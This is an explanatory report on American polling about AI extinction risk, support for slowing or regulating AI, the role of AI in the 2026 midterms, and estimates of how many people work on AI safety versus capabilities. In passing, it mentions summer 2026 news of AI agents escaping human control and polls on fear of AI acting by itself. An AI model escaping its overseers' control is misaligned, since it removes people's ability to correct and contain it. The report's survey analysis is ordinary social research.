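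The researchers' earlier survey, in April 2023, offered verbal answers about the likelihood of extinction, and an estimated 66 percent of Americans chose "not at all likely". That is hard to reconcile with a median of 15 percent two months later. The change of format probably accounts for most of the difference. General worry about AI barely rose between the two surveys, even though the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in between and the researchers showed it to respondents in June. A person who would say "not at all likely" may still write 5 or 10 when asked to fill in a percentage, and some people write 50 to mean they have no idea. The "1 in X" experiment by Karger and colleagues is another reason not to take the public's 15 percent at face value.

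In the same survey, an estimated 59 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 percent disagreed. Some of those who agreed must have given extinction a low probability, which is consistent with the statement's wording.

### How YouGov tested its own question

YouGov's first poll of April 2023 drew complaints that earlier questions had steered people's answers to the one about the end of the human race. Before that question, YouGov had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether researchers should pause some AI development. The question about a pause mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity".

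YouGov therefore ran the second poll with several changes:

- It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions.
- It first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, whatever the cause.
- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and put the question about concern only to people who did not call this impossible. Ten percent did.
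- It listed AI alongside the eight other possible causes.

The result hardly changed, with 19 percent very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned in the first poll, compared with 18 and 28 percent in the second. This is good evidence that the complaints were wrong about the size of the effect. It doesn't prove that each change had no effect, because some could have cancelled others out. Letting people answer that extinction by AI is impossible should lower the number of worried answers, while asking several questions in a row about the end of humanity might raise it.

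The retest also barely changed the main wording, which could explain much of the gap between YouGov's 45 percent and the Quinnipiac University Poll's 73 percent. YouGov asks about the possibility that AI *will cause* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about future systems that *could potentially threaten* human survival. Something can be a threat without ending humanity, and nearly anyone who has followed the news can accept that a future system could potentially be one.

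The two pollsters also treat undecided people differently. YouGov surveys people online and offers "not sure" as an answer, which 18 percent chose in April 2026. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, as it explains in an earlier poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only about 2 percent of its respondents gave no opinion on human survival. Among people who did give an opinion, 54 percent were concerned in the YouGov survey and about 74 percent in Quinnipiac's. Leaving out the undecided shrinks the gap from 28 points to 20. The wording, the interview method and six months of news between the surveys must account for the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

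### The trend before the summer of 2026

YouGov has asked the same question repeatedly since 2023, so its results can show whether opinion has changed. The table sets them beside answers to another YouGov question, about whether AI's effects on society will be negative. The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov (2023), the December 2024 figure from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and the 2025 figures from a later YouGov report.

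| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

Most of these polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error near four points. Chance alone can produce a difference of five or six points between two such polls. The rise from 36 to 45 percent is therefore probably real, the rise from 37 to 43 percent is borderline, and the difference between 43 and 45 percent is small enough to be chance.

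Concern fell after 2023 and then recovered, and in April 2026 it was almost exactly where it had been three years earlier. AI had become far more capable in the meantime, and many more people had used it, so the state of the technology alone doesn't explain the public's answers.

The share who were *very* concerned has been even steadier, at 19 and 18 percent in the two polls of April 2023, 16 percent in June 2025 and 18 percent in April 2026. Most of the change in overall concern came from the share who were mildly concerned.

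Public concern about extinction and general pessimism about AI both rose between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2025. Some people may have thought harder about extinction, but it seems at least as likely that they came to dislike AI because of jobs, deepfakes or the amount of machine-made text, and that this made their answers to every question about it more negative.

People's general outlook on AI is about as stable as their reports of how often they use it, which is a matter of fact. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between their two answers about AI's effect on the country, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to the others and 0 that the first answer was no guide to the second. The correlation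 for how often they used AI was 0.66. This bears on an argument that one reader of the 2023 results made in the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, that people who know nothing about an idea will give a pollster answers that are easily swayed and don't affect how they act. Nobody has published the same test for extinction, a stranger subject on which answers may well be less stable.

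### Did the news of summer 2026 change minds?

Annenberg's second round of interviews ended on 19 July, before most of the summer's news about AI agents escaping control and well before Coxon resigned, so its results reflect what people thought before those events. The share expecting AI to harm the United States over the next ten years was 41.9 percent in February and March and 39.5 percent in June and July, a difference well within the margin of error.

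Most of the pollsters who asked about human survival in September, when the warnings were on front pages, were asking for the first time. Quinnipiac's March release reported that 80 percent of Americans were concerned about AI in general but included nothing on human survival, so its 73 percent in September has no earlier figure to compare with. The Politico and ABC questions have no published earlier results either. YouGov's 45 percent from April and Quinnipiac's 73 percent come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that fear rose by 28 points.

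Quinnipiac did repeat one question, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share who thought it would do more harm rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, and was 53 percent at the end of September. The large increase came before the summer, and the share did not rise further after a month of warnings about extinction. People could still have become more afraid for humanity without changing their views about their own daily lives.

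The remaining evidence is YouGov's repeat of its old question, which suggests that concern has risen among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published around the time of Coxon's resignation, reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent now, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The two polls are three years apart, so the increase among liberals can't all be attributed to the summer. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, a 19-point increase among them would raise the national figure by roughly five points, from the mid-forties to about 50 percent.

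The news may have raised concern by a few points, mostly on the left, but no published poll shows a jump. It did persuade many people that the warnings were sincere. In the Politico survey, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. It is striking that so many thought the leaders were sincere, given that 74 percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in them.

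Worry about extinction may have grown in Britain too. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same weeks, but worry about AI's impact covers more than extinction. The percentages above all describe Americans, and there is no good reason to assume they hold for other countries.

### Who worries most

In 2023, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60 versus 30 percent). Young people were also more concerned about climate change, asteroids and aliens, though not about nuclear weapons or world war. Part of the difference is therefore that young people are more inclined to worry about the end of humanity in general.

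Frequent users of AI were also more concerned, with 63 percent worried compared with 37 percent of people who never used it. Age, rather than AI use itself, could explain much of this gap, because young people probably made up a large part of the frequent users. MarketingProfs reports a similar pattern at the end of 2024, when 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 percent of all respondents.

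Party affiliation used to make almost no difference to how worried people were, and another contributor to the 2023 forum discussion guessed that extinction from AI would eventually become a liberal issue. YouGov's latest figures and the ABC survey both support this. In the ABC survey, 40 percent of Democrats, 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, and many voters follow politicians they support. That can't fully explain the gap, because the parties already differed by March, when 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI in general.

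The division is still mild by American standards. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the Politico results by vote in the 2024 presidential election. Among both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17 percent thought destruction was almost certain. Harris voters were more likely to see a significant risk (26 percent, compared with 17 percent of Trump voters).

### How extinction compares with other worries about AI

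The public ranks the dangers of AI much as researchers do, with extinction well down the list. In April 2026 YouGov asked about 15 possible results of AI besides extinction, showing each person a random ten. Sixty-three percent were very concerned about deepfakes, 57 percent about a decline of human oversight in decisions, 45 percent about the replacement of jobs and 44 percent about harmful weapons. The reinforcement of social biases drew the least concern of the 15, but the 37 percent who were very concerned about it were still about twice the 18 percent who were very concerned about the end of the human race.

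The ABC survey found the same order. Seventy-three percent of people saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 percent that economic inequality would increase. Extinction came last of the five, at 33 percent.

People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to make a plague may well say that AI could end humanity without having thought about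 AI escaping human control. Pollsters who ask only whether AI could end humanity count both fears together.

### The general outlook of experts and the public

The public is far more pessimistic about AI overall than the people who work on it. The Pew Research Center asked both groups similar questions for *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 17 percent of the public. In the summer of 2026, Annenberg found that 18 percent of Americans expected a positive impact over ten years, 39.5 percent a negative one and 35 percent an equal mixture.

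Much of this pessimism is about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71 percent of adults expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024, and that 5 percent expect more jobs. Medicine is the main exception. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 percent expected AI to help medical research and 16 percent expected it to do harm.

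About half of the optimists in the 2023 ESPAI also saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so Pew's comparison doesn't show that experts are unworried about extinction. Among the public, heavy users of AI also combine optimism with worry. They were the group most concerned about extinction in 2023, but in Annenberg's 2026 survey 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of people who don't use it.

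Experts and the public are closer on extinction than on AI in general. In 2023 the public's median estimate was 15 percent for extinction by 2100, while AI researchers' median was 5 percent for a wider outcome that also included permanent disempowerment. But the public's most common answer, around 1 percent, was lower than the researchers' median.

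## What does the public want done, and how much does it care?

Most American voters who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity don't treat AI as a political priority. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to Jain, its director of political data, 27 percent thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

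Only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. Expecting extinction made almost no difference to how voters ranked AI, since roughly 7 percent of those who expected it put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else, a gap small enough to be chance. About two thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction likely, so they were presumably concerned about jobs, data centres or something else.

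### Why worry and priorities come apart

People who tell a pollster that extinction is likely don't have to weigh it against other issues, as they do when they can choose only two. If many of the 27 percent were just agreeing with an alarming statement, their answers wouldn't affect which issues they chose. Other evidence also suggests that the worry is shallow. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 US adults that April and estimated that 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, though 46 percent told YouGov the same month that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. A pollster could test how firmly people hold these views by asking them again months later, or by inviting them to donate part of their survey fee to a group that works on the danger.

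Voters may also mean what they say but expect extinction long after the next election. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 percent of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. Timing can explain only part of the gap, though. If the same proportion (9 in 22) of The Argument's 27 percent were thinking of the next ten years, they would make up about 11 percent of voters, far more than the 2 percent who also ranked AI highly. This comparison is rough because the two surveys worded their questions differently. Asking people when they expect extinction would show how much timing matters. If it matters a lot, those who expect extinction soon should rank AI much higher than those who expect it in 2090.

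A sense of powerlessness could have the same effect. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in 2026, said voters were angry about a world "less and less in their control" rather than about any one thing AI had done (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Rethink Priorities found that daily worry about AI was more closely tied to expecting general harm than to expecting extinction. It suggested that people find losing a job easier to imagine and may feel more able to do something about it. A pollster could test this explanation by describing a specific remedy, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban the development of superintelligence, to a random half of respondents and seeing whether that half ranked AI higher.

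Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical until people feel it in their own lives. Jain compares it with abortion. Polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. If he is right, a crisis short of extinction could make AI a leading issue within months.

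### AI among other threats

In its 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 42 percent would choose nuclear war and 4 percent would choose AI, which ranked below climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to pick AI (6 versus 3 percent), mainly because so many Democrats picked climate change.

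A question like this one prompts people to think of AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities instead asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The table compares their answers with a 2023 YouGov poll that let Britons choose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Written in unprompted, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
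|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people who wrote their own answers gave three, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two on average. Choosing fewer answers should make the figures in the right-hand column lower, yet the figure for AI is almost twice as high. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly if they write it down. In an earlier survey with the same open format, 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents named AI.

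These rankings all predate the summer of 2026, and AI may well have risen since then. As with the worries researchers named in the University College London survey, a low rank doesn't mean people think the danger is small.

### Slow down, pause or stop

In September 2026, in the weeks after Coxon's resignation, several pollsters asked about the pace of AI development. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered adults four options, 30 percent said development of powerful AI systems should stop until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said it should slow down.

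The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48 percent of respondents in Politico's survey wanted a pause in AI development, 31 percent wanted development to continue and 22 percent didn't know. A pause was more popular than continuing among both Donald Trump's 2024 voters (44 to 40 percent) and Kamala Harris's (58 to 28 percent).

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing. The rest were unsure or did not answer. CBS News found that most people wanted slower development but very few wanted to stop AI completely.

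In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent wanted to stop or slow down, while only 48 percent wanted a pause in the Politico survey. This is probably because the polls offered different options. Quinnipiac let people choose to slow down, whereas Politico offered only pausing, continuing and not knowing. Quinnipiac's "stop" was also much milder than stopping AI altogether, since it was temporary and applied only to powerful systems.

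Support for a pause doesn't seem to have grown much in three years. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25 percent would oppose it. YouGov found 58 to 61 percent support that month, using three different wordings. Rethink Priorities thought its figure might be lower because its wording was more neutral, describing the views of technology leaders on both sides. But YouGov still found 60 percent support with a wording that included an opposing argument, so differences in the samples or answer options may matter as much.

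### Rules and money

Larger majorities want regulation. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91 percent thought it was important for the United States to set up guardrails for AI, and 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting standards.

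Majorities this large are good evidence that people want some regulation, but not of how much they want. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety report to a government veto over new models. Support can also vary a lot between similar questions. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55 percent were in favour. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question and estimated support at 70 percent. News about AI may have changed some minds, but the surveys also recruited people differently, and Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves".

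None of these questions is about public spending on safety research. Support for regulation doesn't imply support for that spending, because companies pay to meet safety standards, while taxpayers or donors pay for most research outside companies. A voter could easily want strict rules for OpenAI and no new federal grants. A useful question would include an amount and a source of funding, since few people object to more safety when no cost is mentioned.

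### When China or costs come up

Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing AI development. CBS News found that most Americans agree with part of this argument, that the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive and must do so faster than China. But when Reuters and Ipsos asked which was more important, 73 percent chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

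A person can hold both views by wanting to win the race but wanting safety more. It is harder to tell whether Americans would still want to slow down if China did not. People who want to slow down and stay ahead may be assuming that the American lead is large enough to allow both, or that China would slow down too. The two polls asked about different things, so comparing them can't show how much mentioning China changes people's answers. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask two random groups the same question and mention China to only one.

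What the public would give up for AI safety is equally hard to test. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards included the words "even if it slows down AI development", but 77 percent of the same respondents wanted AI companies to stop or slow down anyway, so for most of them this was not a drawback. A harder test would be to ask about delaying the medical and scientific breakthroughs that CBS found Americans expect from AI, which might get a different answer.

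Voters in The Argument's poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which Jain describes as already the most exposed to AI. They also said they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, doubted that people had thought this through, since a basic income could mean $15,000 a year or $50,000.

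### Polls by groups with a cause

News organisations and universities ran most of the polls above. Political groups also commission polls, and have reasons to choose wording that favours their side and to publicise only the results they like.

In Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), midterm voters agreed by a 48-point margin that more regulation is needed to protect against AI's risks and threats. The report labels the two answers to each question "progressive" and "conservative", and their shares add up to 100 percent in its other results, so the margin implies a split of about 74 to 26. Navigator also offers advice on political messages, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but the result is almost the same as the 73 to 23 percent that Reuters and Ipsos found for safety over staying ahead.

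Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll publicised by Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). That result measures which party voters preferred on data centres, not how dangerous they think AI is.

### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won their largest majority in Congress in half a century. The campaign followed two months of warnings about extinction, so it was a good test of whether fear of AI affects votes.

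Hardly any voters named AI when they had to give their main reasons. In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI came last at 1 percent, the firm's founder told the panel that Mills covered. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that NBC News found in October that 3 percent of voters considered AI data centres the country's most important issue. Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026) reports a J.L. Partners poll in which a third of voters chose the cost of living or the economy, and no other issue got more than 9 percent.

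The list was similar even when voters could choose five issues. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that in Navigator's survey of 3,000 midterm voters, 60 percent put inflation and the cost of living in their top five. Jobs and the economy came next (39 percent), followed by healthcare (34 percent), Social Security and Medicare, corruption, and immigration.

Exit polls seem to contradict this, since CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But a voter can call several things a major factor and only one the most important. Similarly, in Britain, more people chose AI from a list of threats than thought of it themselves.

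Local votes are better evidence that some people will act on their dislike of AI. Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. These results are less representative of the country than they sound. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Places that hold such votes are also likely to be places where people already object to a project.

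The ballots also don't show that voters were trying to prevent extinction. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School thought that broader anxiety about AI also influenced them, and CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby. But someone who votes to keep a data centre out of her town may not mind if it is built in the next county, and moving it there would not slow AI.

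Reason argues that data centres mattered because anger about them fed into anger about prices, the most common top concern among voters. That may be right, but it would make opposition to data centres part of the cost-of-living vote rather than a sign of fear for humanity. Reason also concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to campaign on it.

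Two political funding networks fought more directly over AI regulation, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) describes their results. Public First (not the research firm that ran Politico's survey) wants stricter rules and gets money from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation and is backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology investors.

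| Network | Spent | Candidates backed | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |

The success rates are weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The two networks spent on opposite sides of a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Many things besides AI can decide a single primary, and the defeat also prompted AI safety advocates to act.

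Politicians can more safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks the midterms changed this, and that members of Congress will now fear angry voters more than the industry's money. The results on data centres give members some reason to fear voters. They have much less reason to fear them over the regulation of advanced AI systems, since few voters chose a candidate based on that issue. Leading the Future's spokesman also noted after the election that any law regulating those systems would need 60 votes in the Senate.

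## How many people work on AI safety, and how many on capabilities?

The case for more AI safety work also depends on the claim that very few people do it. The most detailed public count, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time workers count as one. Advocates often compare this with 30,000 to 100,000 researchers who make AI more capable, which would be 27 to 91 for each safety FTE. That capability figure is little better than a guess, while anyone can check the safety count against its list of organisations.

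### The 2025 count

Stephen McAleese published the count as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) on the discussion forum LessWrong. He used Google and an AI research tool to search for organisations, and Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS shared data with him. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time-equivalent staff.

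He separated technical work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying what happens inside them, from non-technical work on policy, governance and advocacy.

| | 2022 count | 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | About 300 | 604 |
| Non-technical | About 100 | 500 |
| Total | About 400 | About 1,100 |

The UK's AI Security Institute had the largest technical team, with 50 full-time equivalents. Anthropic had 40, the testing organisation METR 31, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. All but 15 of the technical organisations had ten people or fewer. Among non-technical organisations, the European AI Office had 50 and the Centre for the Governance of AI 40.

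The two counts imply that technical staff grew by about 26 percent a year. McAleese also fitted a curve to his data for 2010 to 2025, which gave 21 percent. The first rate is too high because some of the organisations he added in 2025 already existed in 2022. The second is probably too low because he assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. For example, his data include 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, while the curve gives about 50.

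### What the count misses

Commenters found errors in both directions, though most thought the total was too low. McAleese counted people at organisations known for safety work, so a professor who studies how models fail but never uses the words "AI safety" would probably not be counted. Several Chinese research groups were missing. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at 18 FTEs rather than the 10 on the list, and another reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

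The policy list may overcount. It counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which also studies ethics and the humanities. Someone who works there guessed that only a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up between his two posts. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he estimated more than 100. If he missed people in his earlier count, he is probably missing some now too. The commenter calculated that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

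McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, which gave lower counts for the early years. His explanation weakens the commenter's calculation but doesn't address the complaint about researchers outside the listed organisations.

### Estimates of a few thousand

80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 is an undercount for the same reason, and estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. Its estimate covers more employers and more kinds of work. For example, it includes work to stop terrorists from using AI to build a virus, which doesn't necessarily address the risk that AI systems seek power for themselves.

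Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimated that 2,000 to 3,500 people work full time on AI safety research. An automated check on the same site found that the cited article said only "a few thousand", and that not all of them focused on power-seeking AI. An earlier 80,000 Hours estimate of 300 people was also weakly supported. A commenter on McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, traced it to a single source, a database called AI Watch.

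The estimates of 1,100 and "a few thousand" don't really conflict. The lower figure is the better estimate of how many people specialise in the safety of advanced AI, though it is probably too low. The higher one is closer to the number of people whose work might reduce some serious harm from AI.

McAleese's count is more than a year old, and the field has probably grown since. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the number he found in the whole field. But these fellowships are mostly temporary training posts. If each lasted three months, 2,000 fellows would add 500 FTEs to that year's total, and many would then need to find a job.

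Safety teams can also shrink quickly. A former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024.

### Safety staff at the leading companies

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI how many people they had working on safety, and the companies declined to tell her. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

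*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of Olson's column, says that she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. The firm identified 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 percent.

Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, counting people who keep systems secure or try to prevent chatbots from worsening users' mental health. It also looked for safety workers among staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report flaws for a reward. This helps to explain why it found 119 safety staff at Anthropic when McAleese had listed 40 technical FTEs six months earlier. McAleese counted only teams working full time on technical safety research, and Anthropic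 was also hiring fast.

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that her numbers were too low, but none gave better ones. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function". xAI did not reply.

Anthropic's objection has some merit, because any count based on job titles misses safety work by people whose main job is something else. If the other 10,600 or so employees of the four companies spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add about 1,060 FTEs to Glass.ai's 373. But a company that did almost no safety work could make the same argument, since outsiders can't see how employees spend their time. The companies could largely settle this by asking a random sample of staff to record their hours for a month and publishing the results.

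Even the total number of employees is hard to learn from the press. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* cites a Fortune report from 1 November 2026 that Anthropic had "more than 2,500" employees. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's filing for its stock market listing, made six days earlier, gave about 5,300 at the end of September. "More than 2,500" is technically true, but dividing the number of safety staff by 2,500 instead of 5,300 would more than double their apparent share of the workforce.

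A small safety staff could also achieve more than its size suggests, so headcounts measure effort better than results. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, at a company of about 4,000 people.

### Where the capability figure comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* includes both ends of the 30,000 to 100,000 range. Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote that there were plausibly about 100,000 capability researchers in the world, compared with about 300 alignment researchers. He also wrote that 30,000 people had attended the ICML conference.

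The quoted range of "30,000 to 100,000" capability researchers takes its lower end from attendance at one conference, ICML, and its upper end from one person's guess, which came with no method. Attendance is a poor measure of how many people do capability research, because students, recruiters and safety researchers also go to ICML, and most of the world's AI engineers don't.

The invitation lists for surveys of researchers offer a rough check on the range. ESPAI's 2023 list had about 20,000 addresses. The University College London team wrote to nearly 100,000 people, so at least that many have AI papers on a preprint site. Both lists are close to the range in size, but they cover different populations, and the second includes scientists who only use AI as a tool. Neither includes the many company engineers who publish nothing, although some of them probably do more to advance AI than most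 authors.

Any count of the people working on AI safety or capabilities depends on who is included. For example, a doctoral student whose program recognises bird calls is an AI researcher, but she contributes almost nothing to the systems that worry safety advocates.

### The ratios

This table shows how much the ratio depends on which numbers are used. The last two rows assume, for illustration, that half of the 11,000 employees at the four companies do research and engineering on AI models. The companies haven't published the real share.

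| Capability side | Safety side | Capability-to-safety ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 researchers | 1,100 (McAleese, all staff) | 27 to 1 |
| 100,000 researchers | 1,100 (McAleese, all staff) | 91 to 1 |
| 30,000 researchers | 600 (McAleese, technical staff) | 50 to 1 |
| 100,000 researchers | 600 (McAleese, technical staff) | 167 to 1 |
| 30,000 researchers | 3,500 (top of the broad range) | 9 to 1 |
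| 100,000 researchers | 2,000 (bottom of the broad range) | 50 to 1 |
| All other staff at four companies, about 10,600 | 373 (Glass.ai) | 28 to 1 |
| Other research staff at four companies, about 5,100 | 373 (Glass.ai) | 14 to 1 |
| Other research staff at four companies, about 5,400 | 85 (McAleese, technical staff at three of them) | 64 to 1 |

The popular estimate of 27 to 91 capability researchers per safety worker includes lobbyists, lawyers and campaigners in the safety total. The capability total of 30,000 to 100,000 leaves out the lobbyists and lawyers who work on that side. Comparing only technical staff is fairer, and it raises the ratio to between 50 and 167 capability researchers per safety researcher.

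But those higher ratios have a different fault, since they compare a narrow count with a broad one. McAleese tried to count full-time safety work at specialised organisations, while the capability figure includes almost anyone connected with machine learning, even people who do a little of it alongside another job. Counting safety researchers as loosely would raise their number and lower the ratio.

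The companies that build the most advanced models are a better basis for comparison, because nearly all their research staff work on those models. Even there, the ratio of capabilities to safety staff is 14 to 1 with Glass.ai's broad definition of safety and 64 to 1 with McAleese's narrow one. If only a third of employees did research and engineering, the 14 to 1 ratio would fall to about 9 to 1.

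Capability staff outnumber safety staff in every row, and correcting the known errors wouldn't reverse that. Even if only half of all employees at the four companies work on models, there would have to be about seven times as many safety staff as Glass.ai found to equal the number of capability staff. The evidence supports the claim that many times more people work on capabilities than on safety, but not a precise ratio such as 91 to 1.

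It is less clear whether the gap is growing. One of McAleese's readers estimated from company staff numbers and the growth in machine-learning papers that capability work was expanding by 30 to 40 percent a year. If capability work grew by 35 percent a year and technical safety work by 21 percent, the ratio of capability to safety work would double in a little over six years.

Anthropic has grown much faster than that, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Those totals include sales and support staff, and Anthropic's safety teams have presumably grown too, so the totals don't show how the company's ratio of safety to capabilities staff has changed.

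### Counting papers instead of people

Counting research papers avoids the problem of job titles and applies the same rule to safety and capability work. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used machine-learning models to sort papers by topic based on their titles and abstracts. It found that about 2 percent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 30,000, were about safety. If every other AI paper counted as capability work, there would be about 49 capability papers for every safety paper.

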